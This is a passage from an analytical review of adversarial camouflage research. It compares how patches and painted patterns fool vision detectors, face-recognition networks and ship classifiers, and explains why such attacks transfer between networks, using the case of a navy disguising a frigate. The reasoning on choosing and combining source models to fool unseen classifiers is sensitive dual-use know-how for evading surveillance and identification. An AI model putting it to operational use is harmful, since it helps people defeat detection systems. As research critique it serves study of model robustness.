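For comparison, they built a simple test like those common in earlier work. It uses one drawing of each type of sign, pasted at a random place on a background photograph and rotated by up to 15 degrees. They optimised separate patches for each test and always used the target model as the source model. The table gives attack success rates. An attack succeeds if the detector misses or mislabels a sign it had detected without the patch.

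| Patch | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | simple | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| | realistic | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | simple | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| | realistic | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| two of 10 × 20 inches | simple | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| | realistic | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

The simple test overstated the success rate in every case, by up to 50 percentage points. The gap was smallest for the largest patches, which is encouraging for painting a whole hull. However, Hingun and colleagues did not test a control patch, so the large patches may have worked partly by hiding much of the sign, regardless of their design.

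These figures probably understate how far the success rate falls when a designer relies on the simple test, because each realistic result comes from patches optimised under realistic conditions. For one set of detectors, trained to resist patches, the researchers also tried patches from the simple test in the realistic one. Against the resistant version of Faster R-CNN, the success rate fell from 43.9% to 2.7%.

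They conclude that success in the simple test does not predict success in the realistic one, and that even the ranking of sign types differs between the two. Their figures support the first point better than the second. The sign types that were hardest to attack in the simple test were generally also the hardest in the realistic one, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 for both YOLOF and Faster R-CNN (leaving out pentagons for the latter).

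The simple test's main weakness was that it could not distinguish between sign types that reached the maximum score. Against YOLOF, seven of the eleven sign types had a success rate of 100%. In the realistic test, their rates ranged from 25.4% for circles to 89.0% for small diamonds.

Part of the agreement is also trivial. A 10-inch square patch covers about 23% of a small rectangular sign but only 6% of a large one, so the small sign should be easier to attack in any reasonable test. Predicting that is easier than predicting which of two patterns of the same size will work better, which is the comparison a navy would need.

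### What the lighting step implies for faded paint

Lighting affected detection more than geometry did. When Hingun and colleagues switched off the lighting step, the mean AP on signs with patches fell from 53.2% to 39.3% for Faster R-CNN and from 47.4% to 30.6% for YOLOF. Replacing the full perspective with a simple shift and scaling lowered AP by only 3.3 and 1.4 points, respectively.

This is also indirect evidence about fading. The fading formula used for the frigate, P' = m + a(P − m), can be rewritten as P' = aP + (1 − a)m, which has the same form as the lighting step. The step reduces the contrast of the patch and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, as fading does to paint on a ship. The patches became clearly weaker with the step on, which agrees with the Norwegian finding that loss of contrast is one of the more harmful kinds of damage. The comparison does not show how much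 fading a pattern can tolerate, because α and β differ from sign to sign and the step changes brightness as well as contrast.

Hingun and colleagues also added random colour changes and noise while optimising the patches, but this made almost no difference. With random colour changes, for example, Faster R-CNN missed between 15.5% and 16.1% of the signs, compared with 15.4% without them. The optimisation already included the real variation in lighting between photographs, so cruder random changes may have added little.

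The patches in this benchmark are digital. To check their realism, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, and compared each photographed patch with a digital copy. The typical error in a pixel's shade was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly a fifth of the stripe contrast of 0.6 in the frigate example. They compared only the appearance of the patches, so it is unknown whether a detector makes the same errors on printed patches as on digital copies.

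## Changing the depth or the training data of the attacked network

The test on the Peugeot could not show why YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car more often than YOLO11 did, because the two detectors differ in many ways. Changing one property of the network at a time is more informative. One of the two groups that discovered adversarial perturbations in 2013 did this from the start, computing altered images on one network and testing them on networks with a different number of layers and on networks trained on different examples. Both kinds of network tended to misclassify the images too, and the group was more surprised by the result for different training data.

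Those images contained faint perturbations, adjusted pixel by pixel. The finding showed that adversarial effects can carry over to another network, but it did not show how much of its effect a painted pattern would keep.

### The frigate grid

In September 2020, Løkken and colleagues made two patterns, each against a single ResNet-18. One network was trained on the narrow data set of 1,800 images of frigates and 1,800 of cruise ships, and the other on the broad data set of 25,000 images of military vessels and 68,000 of civilian vessels. They then tested both patterns on a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 trained on each data set, for twelve combinations of pattern and target.

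To pass the initial screening, each classifier could make at most three errors on 191 images of frigates and cruise ships. It also had to pass the checkerboard test mentioned earlier and a similar test with pieces of cruise ship photographs in the marked area. All of them passed, so these unoptimised designs were not enough to fool any of the targets.

Every combination was then tested on the same six frigate photographs. The paper shows the confidences as bar charts and gives counts in the text for only some combinations.

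| Target model | Narrow-data pattern | Broad-data pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, narrow data | fooled on 5 of 6 (source model) | fooled on 1 of 6 |
| ResNet-34, narrow data | fooled on 1 of 6 | about the same as the broad-data ResNet-34 |
| ResNet-50, narrow data | less reliable, no count | fooled more than the broad-data ResNet-50 |
| ResNet-18, broad data | no effect | easily fooled, no count (source model) |
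| ResNet-34, broad data | no effect | no count |
| ResNet-50, broad data | no effect | less confident on one photograph |

Going from 18 to 34 layers with the same training data cut the narrow-data pattern's successes from five to one. Changing to the broad data at the same depth cut them from five to none. A difference of one photograph is far too small to show that training data matters more than depth.

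The grid also lacks a useful baseline, a second ResNet-18 trained on the same images as the source model but from different random starting weights. If the pattern fooled this network on only two of the six photographs, most of the apparent effect of depth would come from retraining.

The clearest result is that the narrow-data pattern did not even reduce the confidence of any of the three broad-data classifiers, whereas the broad-data pattern fooled the narrow-data ResNet-18 once. Løkken and colleagues attribute this to the broad data set containing the narrow one. The broad-data pattern was developed against a classifier trained on frigates and cruise ships as well as other vessels, while the narrow-data pattern was never developed against a classifier trained on those other types.

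This explanation is plausible. To fool the narrow-data classifier, a pattern only has to make a frigate look more like a cruise ship than another frigate. A classifier that has also seen corvettes, landing ships and many kinds of civilian ships presumably relies on different features. But the explanation rests on a difference between one success and none. Løkken and colleagues call the results "somewhat inconclusive" and ask for more research.

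Both patterns made the narrow-data ResNet-50 less reliable. The broad-data pattern affected it more than it did the broad-data ResNet-50, even though the latter was trained on the same data as the source model. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it. Both patterns are striped, so perhaps this network is easily disturbed by stripes. Randomly chosen stripes would have been a better control for this than a checkerboard.

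The six photographs also seem to be among the 500 that the group used to train the generators, because the same six frigates appear in the examples of training images and in the results. Success on new photographs might therefore be lower, even against the source model.

### Depth and training data in face recognition

*Adversarial Camouflage*, the study of painted faces, allows similar comparisons with many more images. It tested IResNets, a variant of the ResNet, with 18, 50 and 100 layers, all trained on the Glint360K collection of real faces. It also tested two IResNet-50s, one trained on the synthetic collection IDiff-Face and the other on the synthetic collection SFace, and two FaceNets, each trained on a different collection of real faces.

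The table gives recognition accuracy for the random control pattern and for the chevrons, the most effective pattern overall. The source model for the chevrons was TransFace, a transformer that was also trained on Glint360K. The first three rows are therefore grey-box tests, and the others are black-box tests.

| Network and training data | Random, generated images | Chevrons, generated images | Random, real faces | Chevrons, real faces |
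|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet-18, Glint360K | 0.889 | 0.168 | 0.990 | 0.972 |
| IResNet-50, Glint360K | 0.902 | 0.310 | 0.957 | 0.801 |
| IResNet-100, Glint360K | 0.762 | 0.117 | 0.984 | 0.950 |
| IResNet-50, IDiff-Face | 0.844 | 0.365 | 0.907 | 0.787 |
| IResNet-50, SFace | 0.889 | 0.041 | 0.902 | 0.680 |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 0.844 | 0.035 | 0.900 | 0.553 |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 0.857 | 0.162 | 0.908 | 0.487 |

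Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with depth. Among the three networks trained on Glint360K, IResNet-50 was the most robust to the chevrons on generated images but the least robust on real faces. An experimenter with only the generated images would therefore have recommended the wrong depth for real faces.

The same holds for patterns other than the chevrons. On generated images, IResNet-50 was the most accurate of the three networks and IResNet-100 the least under all six optimised patterns and both random ones. On real faces, IResNet-18 was the most accurate and IResNet-50 the least under both optimised patterns and the random one. The order therefore depends on the images and not on whether the pattern was optimised.

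Subtracting the accuracy under the chevrons from the accuracy under the random pattern isolates the effect of optimisation. On generated images, this difference ranges from 0.59 to 0.72 across the three depths and from 0.48 to 0.85 across the three training sets for IResNet-50, so it varies more with training data. On real faces, it ranges from 0.02 to 0.16 across depths and from 0.12 to 0.22 across training sets, so it varies slightly more with depth.

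The results for the two FaceNets are inconclusive. On generated images, the version trained on CASIA-WebFace was more vulnerable than the one trained on VGGFace2, but on real faces it was less vulnerable.

The researchers conclude from their digital tests that networks trained on real faces are generally more robust than those trained on synthetic ones. But the two synthetic datasets, IDiff-Face and SFace, gave very different results, so whether the training faces are real or synthetic is a poor predictor of the pattern's effect. On generated images, the IResNet-50 trained on IDiff-Face was more accurate under the chevrons than the same architecture trained on real faces, while the one trained on SFace failed almost completely.

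### Whether it helps to share something with the source model

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box suggest that a pattern works best on its source model and worst on a network that shares nothing with it. The same study tests this with flat overlays on photographs, using four networks as both sources and targets. The next table gives the accuracy under the best chevron pattern from each source, with colours chosen freely.

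| Source model | Target: IResNet-50, Glint360K | Target: TransFace, Glint360K | Target: IResNet-50, IDiff-Face | Target: FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet-50, Glint360K | 0.644 | 0.785 | 0.683 | 0.152 |
| TransFace, Glint360K | 0.530 | 0.466 | 0.423 | 0.023 |
| IResNet-50, IDiff-Face | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.507 | 0.090 |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 0.579 | 0.364 | 0.555 | 0.006 |
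| none (average of 100 random patterns) | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.844 |

The pattern made on the Glint360K version of IResNet-50 provides the most direct comparison. Accuracy was 0.21 lower than the average for random patterns both on TransFace, which has the same training data as that network, and on the IDiff-Face version of IResNet-50, which has the same architecture. It was 0.69 lower on FaceNet, which has different training data and a different architecture.

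In three of the four columns, a pattern from another source reduced recognition more than the pattern made on the target itself. TransFace, for example, recognised 47% of faces under its own pattern but only 36% under the one made on FaceNet. This can only happen if the optimisation of the white-box pattern stopped at a mediocre solution, although the researchers ran it ten times per source to prevent that.

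FaceNet and TransFace were each most vulnerable to stripes made on that same network, but both versions of IResNet-50 were most vulnerable to stripes made on FaceNet. FaceNet was again the most vulnerable network, whichever network the stripes were made on.

The comparison with random patterns is approximate, because the random patterns were tested on 100 people and the optimised ones on a larger set. The face patterns also consist of just a few colours, a width and an angle. A generator that can set every pixel of a frigate's pattern has far more freedom to exploit one network, so its patterns may depend more on that network.

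### Detectors that share their training data

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* tested its splinter patterns on YOLO detectors of several sizes, from versions 9 to 12. All were trained on COCO, so the comparison varies the architecture but not the training data.

Compared with the random control patterns, the adversarial patterns lowered AP by about 0.37 on average over all detectors and palettes. In the earlier test on the source model, YOLOv10b, the average drop over the five palettes was 0.36, so the patterns were no less effective on average when the detector changed.

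However, the drop varied widely around this average. The mean drop was 0.18 for YOLOv9e and 0.27 for YOLOv12n, but 0.50 for YOLOv9s and 0.51 for YOLOv10s. YOLOv9e and YOLOv9s are a large and a small version of the same design, yet their drops differ almost as much as the two extremes. A detector's generation is therefore of little use for predicting the drop unless its size is also known.

Size does not predict the drop either, since YOLOv12n is also small. The researchers point out that the smallest models detect people less well to begin with. Under the random patterns, their AP is about 20 points below that of the largest models in the same generation. A detector with a low initial AP has fewer points to lose, so a small drop may only mean that it was already missing many people.

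Another experiment in the paper shows this with a single detector. The researchers cut the people out of their scenes and placed them on new backgrounds, where YOLOv10b found them more easily, perhaps because the cutting left a visible border. Averaged over the five palettes, its AP under the random patterns rose from 0.63 to 0.87, and the drop caused by optimisation grew from 0.36 to 0.44. But as a share of the starting AP, the drop shrank from 57% to 50%. The patterns and the network were the same, so a difference of 0.08 between two detectors could come from their different starting APs alone.

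The researchers advise caution about these results because YOLOv10b was the only source model. All the detectors also belong to the YOLO line and were trained on the same images, so the test cannot show how well the patterns would work against a detector trained on different ones.

### Changing the training data of a detector

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tries to separate cross-training transfer, in which the target has the same architecture but different training data, from cross-network transfer, in which the architecture differs.

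To make the detector return "dog" or "bird", they placed patterns on eight parts of the clothing of computer-generated people. They rendered the people in 20 scenes, from 18 camera positions and at three levels of brightness. The source models were two versions of Faster R-CNN, one using ResNet-101 to extract features and the other using VGG-16, an older and shallower network. Both were trained on the VOC 2007 and 2012 image datasets.

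The table shows how often each detector still labelled a walking figure correctly at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Target detector | Training data | No pattern | VGG-16 pattern | ResNet-101 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 0.95 | 0.04 (source) | 0.10 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.06 (source) |
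| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | VOC 2007 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | VOC 2007 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | COCO | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

(The paper lists some pairs with different architectures under cross-training, so the comparisons here go by the individual rows.)

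Changing only the training data made very little difference. With the VGG-16 pattern, the detector found 4% of the figures on the source network and 8% on the version trained on less data. With the ResNet-101 pattern, it found 6% and 10%.

This was an easy test, however, because the source model's training data included all the 2007 images used to train the target. On the Norwegian group's explanation, transfer should be easier in this direction. Huang and colleagues did not test the reverse, in which a pattern made on a detector trained only on the 2007 images is applied to one trained on both editions. That case corresponds to the direction that failed for the frigates.

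When only the architecture changed, transfer depended strongly on the direction. The ResNet-101 pattern worked almost as well on VGG-16 as on ResNet-101, but the ResNet-101 detector still found 78% of the figures when attacked with the VGG-16 pattern.

The detector's overall design also matters, apart from the network that extracts the features. R-FCN, another type of detector, used a ResNet-101 and was trained on the 2007 images. It still found 41% of the figures under the ResNet-101 pattern, compared with 10% for the corresponding Faster R-CNN.

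The two detectors trained on COCO give the best comparison of depth. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 each differ from the ResNet-101 source by 51 layers and use the same type of block. With the ResNet-101 pattern, the ResNet-50 detector still found 78% of the figures, while the ResNet-152 detector found only 43%. The VGG-16 pattern also fooled the ResNet-152 detector more, so in this pair the deeper detector was easier to fool whether or not the source resembled it.

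The controls support the claim that optimisation caused the effect on the two source models. Army-style clothing and patterns taken from natural images lowered these models' detection rates for walking figures by at most 2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues did not report these controls for the other detectors, so an ordinary design might account for more of the effect on those detectors.

They also photographed two real cars with and without patterns. The detector recognised the patterned cars in 29 of 120 photographs and the plain cars in every photograph. They report one detection rate for this test and do not compare several detectors, so the test does not measure transfer on a real object.

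### Transformers and vision-language models

The networks in the frigate grid are all convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Recent targets also include transformers, which divide the image into pieces and calculate how strongly each piece should influence the others, and vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. A navy would want to know whether patterns made on convolutional networks still work on these newer models.

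Earlier tests by Kumar and Agarwal suggested that patches made on older classifiers might not transfer to transformers, since they almost never succeeded against ViT-B/16. But they also seldom succeeded against ResNet-50, a convolutional network that had not been used to make them.

*Adversarial Camouflage* concludes that transformers are significantly more robust than convolutional networks, but its results support this only on generated images. On those images, its three transformers were the most accurate of the ten networks under the chevrons, with scores between 0.44 and 0.50. On real faces, the transformers scored between 0.907 and 0.944, below both IResNet-18 and IResNet-100 and above only the weaker convolutional networks.

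TransFace, the network used to make the chevrons, had the highest accuracy of all ten networks on generated images. On real faces, five other networks did worse than TransFace. The pattern had transferred from a fairly robust network to more fragile ones, so even a white-box test can understate the pattern's effect on other networks.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (March 2026) reports a larger test. In its method, an image generator repaints a vehicle in a photograph to resemble its surroundings or a common feature of the scene, such as grass or a building. The researchers first trained the generator without a detector to imitate this style, then trained it further to lower a detector's confidence.

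They used two source models, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based ViTDet, and tested on 400 ordinary photographs from COCO and 728 aerial photographs from New Zealand (the LINZ set). The table gives the detectors' AP in per cent and the vision-language models' accuracy in recognising that a vehicle was present.

| Photographs and source model | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Vision-language models |
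|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no camouflage | 85.6 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 87.5 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 15.8 (source) | 40.0 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 31.8 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 38.5 | 15.9 (source) | 34.4 | 39.6 | 33.0 |
| LINZ, no camouflage | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 22.9 (source) | 33.7 | 32.3 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 11.4 | 12.4 (source) | 38.6 | 25.2 | 11.3 |

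The smallest drop on an unseen detector was from 85.6 to 38.5, a difference of 47.1 percentage points that the paper reports as "47.1%". ViTDet was not especially robust. On the COCO photographs, the camouflage transferred about equally well in both directions between the convolutional detector and the transformer. On the aerial photographs, the camouflage made for ViTDet worked better on Faster R-CNN than the camouflage made for Faster R-CNN.

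Some of this effect is ordinary camouflage. The researchers also evaluated the repainted vehicles from the first stage of training, before any detector was involved. On the COCO photographs, these lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN from 85.6 to about 66, averaged over the two ways of choosing a style. That is 41% of the drop that the ViTDet camouflage caused on the same detector. The share ranges from 16% to 45% over the four tests between Faster R-CNN and ViTDet. (One supplementary table appears to swap the two photograph collections in its rows for the finished camouflage, so the calculation uses the main results.)

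The paper does not report the style-only control for YOLOv5, YOLOv8 or the vision-language models. On aerial photographs, the vision-language models' accuracy fell from 96% to about 11%. But these photographs are only 112 pixels wide before enlargement, and a car in them is about 35 pixels long. If the generator makes such a car look like the trees beside it, a person might overlook it too. Without the control, we can't tell whether an adversarial pattern or good conventional camouflage caused the drop.

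The comparison with a ship is also limited because the generator designs a new camouflage for every photograph, while a frigate has to keep the same pattern in all of them. Some repainted vehicles were moved to other backgrounds of the same type, where AP fell from 99.5% to 38.2%, but only Faster R-CNN, the source model, was tested on those images.

Their physical test also used only the source model, Faster R-CNN, so their claim of transfer to the physical world applies only to that model. They projected 15 camouflaged images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed the result with a phone. Faster R-CNN missed every vehicle, an attack success rate of 100%. However, a detection counted only if its confidence exceeded 0.948 for the aerial scenes or 0.806 for the COCO scenes, the thresholds that had given the best F1 scores on other photographs. The paper reports confidences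 of up to almost 0.55 and 0.71 under the camouflage, so some of these vehicles might have counted as detected at the more common threshold of 0.5.

### Whether depth or training data predicts transfer

Neither the depth of a network nor its training data reliably predicts how vulnerable it is to adversarial patterns. Deeper networks were more vulnerable among the detectors of Huang and colleagues, but the face networks showed no consistent trend with depth. In the frigate grid, the effect of depth can't be separated from the effect of simply training another network.

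Training data seems somewhat more likely to matter when the target has learned to recognise a much wider range of objects than the source. In 18 tests, the narrow-data frigate pattern had no visible effect on any of the three broad-data classifiers, at any depth, although the tests used only six photographs and one pattern. When the target had learned from part of the source's data, as with the detectors of Huang and colleagues, the attack lost almost none of its effect. A designer who has to guess would therefore do better to use a source trained on too many types of ship than on too few.

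The face study suggests that the accuracy drop from an unoptimised random pattern predicts the drop from the chevrons better than the target network's depth or training data does. On real faces, the random pattern lowered accuracy by 0.01 for IResNet-18, 0.04 for the IResNet-50 trained on Glint360K and 0.09 for the FaceNet trained on VGGFace2. The chevrons lowered it by 0.03, 0.19 and 0.51 respectively. Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between the two drops is about 0.95 on real faces and about 0.7 on generated images.

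The recognition threshold may be part of the reason. If a network's similarity scores for the same person are only just above the threshold, any paint can push them below it, so patterns seem to transfer easily to that network even if it has nothing in common with the source network.

This predictor would not have helped with the frigates, because the checkerboard and the cruise ship fragments left all the classifiers confident. A navy could look for more sensitive controls, such as random stripes of the same width and contrast as the pattern, and record the change in confidence instead of counting errors. If the narrow-data ResNet-50 also became less reliable under random stripes, its odd result in the grid would be weak evidence about transfer.

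## Why patterns transfer, and whether several source models help

Depth and training data are indirect clues to transfer because they describe how a network was made. Comparing gradients is a more direct measure, since two networks with similar gradients on a picture are sensitive to the same changes in its pixels. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used gradient similarity to estimate how much of an attack carries over from one model to another.

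### The angle between two gradients

Let x be a photograph of an unpainted frigate and d the change that a designer makes to it. As the loss ℓ we can use the target model's raw score for "civilian" minus its raw score for "military". The loss is negative while the network returns "military" and positive once it returns "civilian". For a small change,

ℓ(x + d) ≈ ℓ(x) + d · g

where g is the target's gradient. The designer has only the source model's gradient, s. Of all changes with length e (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), the one that raises the source's loss fastest points along s, so d = e s / |s|. Substituting this gives the increase in the target's loss:

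Δℓ ≈ e (s · g) / |s| = e |g| cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the source and target are the same model, cos θ is 1 and the increase is e|g|. So cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

Suppose the target's gradient has a norm of 2, the cosine is 0.3 and e is 0.5. A white-box attack raises the loss by 1.0 and the transferred attack raises it by 0.3. If the loss was −0.8 before painting, the white-box attack brings it to 0.2 and the target returns "civilian", but the transferred attack brings it only to −0.5 and the target still returns "military". To fool the target on this photograph, the transferred change would need a length of 1.33, compared with 0.4 for the white-box change.

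The norm matters as much as the cosine. A target with a norm of 6 and a cosine of 0.1 would have the same increase of 0.3. A large norm could explain why the FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace was vulnerable to patterns from every source.

The formula can also be used to predict how well a worn pattern would work on a new classifier. If the paint fades towards the shade of the bare hull and keeps half its contrast, e halves. With a cosine of 0.3, the worn pattern would then have 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the fresh pattern's white-box effect. Demontis and colleagues do not discuss fading, and the prediction is only as accurate as the approximation behind it.

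They tested this explanation on Android malware and on images of handwritten eights and nines, using 5,900 images to train each target model and a separate 5,900 to train each source model. When the gradients of two models were better aligned, the attacks computed on them were more alike, and the transferred attack came closer to causing as many errors as a white-box attack. Measuring the alignment requires no attack, but it requires the target's gradients, which a navy would not have for a foreign classifier.

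### Why the estimate is weaker for bold paint

The formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. The next term in the expansion grows with the square of the change, so a change five times as large multiplies the first term by 5 and the next by 25. The perturbations of Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.06. On a grey hull of shade 0.5, the frigate's stripes of 0.2 and 0.8 change each pixel by 0.3, about five times as much. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can also hold for larger changes if the classifier is nearly linear, but a deep ship classifier may not be.

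The designer of a painted pattern also recalculates the gradient at every step, averages over many views and may have to keep to a palette, so the finished pattern may not point along the source model's gradient at the bare hull. An experimenter with access to the target model could account for this by averaging the target's gradient over a series of pictures between the bare ship and the painted one. If the series is fine enough, the dot product of this average and the total change in the picture gives the increase in the target's loss.

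Some earlier results fit the simple formula badly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that the gradients of different networks were perpendicular, which under the formula would make the cosine zero and rule out transfer, yet many altered images transferred. The table gives the share of 100 altered images that each network still classified correctly.

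| Source model | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

Every network had classified all the original images correctly, so the altered ones fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Sharing an architecture family made little difference. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the images made on VGG-16 and about the same share of those made on the two deeper ResNets.

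Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest a partial explanation: the boundaries between classes lie in similar places in different networks even where the gradients differ. The cosines may also have been small but not zero. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look like a right angle but would be nearly 20 times the typical value for random directions, and a large enough change to the picture could make up for the small cosine.

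The size of the changes fits this second explanation. Images altered by a typical amount of less than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale fooled their source model but transferred poorly, while those in the table were altered by about 23. Painting a hull is also a large change, so a near-zero cosine at the bare hull would not rule out transfer.

### Simple and complex source models

Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model, mostly by varying the regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. In attacks on trained models, the simple versions were better sources on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the source training data. They were also harder to fool as targets, because their gradients were smaller.

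The proposed reason is that a complex model's loss has many small peaks. The optimisation climbs the nearest one, which may not exist in another model, even one of the same type trained on other examples. A simple model has a smoother loss, so the optimisation has to change the picture more, but the result is more likely to raise the loss of other models too.

This is not a reason to prefer ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 as a source. The two neural networks in the digit experiment had two hidden layers of 50 units and differed only in regularisation. Demontis and colleagues also warn that complexity can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

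*Adversarial Camouflage*, the study of painted faces, reports a partly contrary result. Its patterns with freely chosen colours transferred better when they were made on more complex networks, but the trend reversed for patterns with a fixed palette. The finding for freely chosen colours is based on three patterns in the generated images. Average accuracy was 0.26 and 0.54 under the two made on TransFace and 0.69 under the one made on IResNet-50.

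The study's flat overlays allow a wider comparison. The next table compares those made on TransFace with those made on the simpler FaceNet, both tested on the two IResNet-50s. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Pattern | Source model | Target trained on Glint360K | Target trained on IDiff-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrons, free colours | FaceNet | 0.579 | 0.555 |
| | TransFace | 0.530 | 0.423 |
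| Stripes, free colours | FaceNet | 0.708 | 0.487 |
| | TransFace | 0.797 | 0.614 |
| Chevrons, fixed palette | FaceNet | 0.831 | 0.705 |
| | TransFace | 0.949 | 0.763 |
| Stripes, fixed palette | FaceNet | 0.941 | 0.771 |
| | TransFace | 0.953 | 0.790 |

TransFace was the better source only for chevrons with free colours, so free colours alone do not explain the reversal. FaceNet and TransFace also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them cannot refute a finding about simple and complex versions of the same model.

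### Shared cues in the training data

The gradient account does not explain why two separately trained networks should have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the networks learn the same fragile cues from their data.

They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number. Let y be +1 for civilian ships and −1 for military ones, and scale f so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive, so that f tends to be higher for civilian ships than for military ones. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each picture. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the network classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can exploit it.

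To test whether such features are real properties of the data, the researchers slightly altered each picture in a training set so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, often the wrong one, and then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new set looked like clear photographs, many of them mislabelled. But a new network trained only on this set performed well on unaltered test photographs with correct labels. The slight changes must therefore have contained information that also distinguishes the classes in real pictures.

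This fits the gradient account. Suppose the source network relies equally on cues A and B, the target network relies equally on A and C, and the gradients of the three cues are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the two networks' gradients is then 0.5, and all of the transfer comes from cue A.

If this is right, replacing the training photographs with others of the same kind should matter little, but changing the kinds of object in them should matter more. Suppose rows of cabin windows appear on 90% of cruise ships and 10% of frigates. In a collection with equal numbers of each, the correlation between windows and the civilian label is 0.8. In a broader collection, where many of the civilian ships are tankers and freighters, windows might appear on only 30% of civilian ships and still on 10% of military ones. The correlation would fall to 0.25. A pattern that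 imitates cabin windows might then fool a classifier trained on the first collection but have little effect on one trained on the second.

The evidence for the first part of the prediction is fairly good. In the digit experiments, the source and the target shared no training images, and the attacks still transferred. Liu, Chen and colleagues also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier with unknown training data and a very different set of labels. This evidence is weaker because Clarifai's training data may have overlapped with theirs.

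The main evidence about changing the kinds of object in the training data is that the narrow-data frigate pattern failed on the broad-data classifiers. This agrees with the prediction but rests on only six photographs. The face study does not support the prediction. Stripes made on the IResNet-50 trained on Glint360K lowered accuracy more than random patterns did, by 0.04 on TransFace, which was trained on the same faces, and by 0.15 on the IResNet-50 trained on synthetic faces. However, TransFace resists most patterns, which could hide an effect of shared data.

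*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, accepts that shared cues explain why adversarial patterns transfer between networks with different architectures and training sets. Ilyas and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge that Nakkiran has constructed adversarial images that do not exploit such cues, so the account need not cover every case. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a rival explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another.

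Ilyas and colleagues experimented with changes that people can hardly see, whereas a painted pattern can also imitate or hide large shapes. Their definition of a robust cue still applies, because it depends on which changes are permitted. A ship's outline may remain a reliable cue under every faint perturbation but not under a coat of paint. Two ship classifiers could therefore share a weakness to paint because both rely on the same visible shapes, even if they share no invisible cues.

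### Optimising against several networks

A pattern made on one network may exploit cues that only this network uses. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by optimising each image against several networks at once. They had found that images made on one network almost never made another return the particular wrong class they had chosen. With several sources, a large proportion did. In the simplest version of the method, the designer minimises a weighted sum of the source models' losses:

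L(x) = α₁L₁(x) + α₂L₂(x) + … + αₙLₙ(x)

The first-order account may explain why using several source models helps. Suppose the sources' gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient of an unseen target. The designer changes the pattern in the direction of the sum of the sources' gradients. The table gives the effect on each network as a share of the effect of a white-box attack on that network alone.

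| Number of source models | Effect on each source | Effect on the unseen target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 71% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% |

The parts of the pattern that affect only one source do not reinforce one another, while the parts that also affect the target add up. Adding sources therefore makes the pattern weaker on each source and stronger on the target. With four sources, it has a larger effect on the target than on the networks used to make it. If the four sources had identical gradients, the effect on the target would remain at 30%, so extra sources help only if they differ from one another and still share something with the target.

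### The pattern made on four ResNets

In September 2020, Løkken and colleagues also trained one generator against four ResNets, with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. All four had been trained on the narrow data set. They aimed to push each network's confidence in "military" below 25%.

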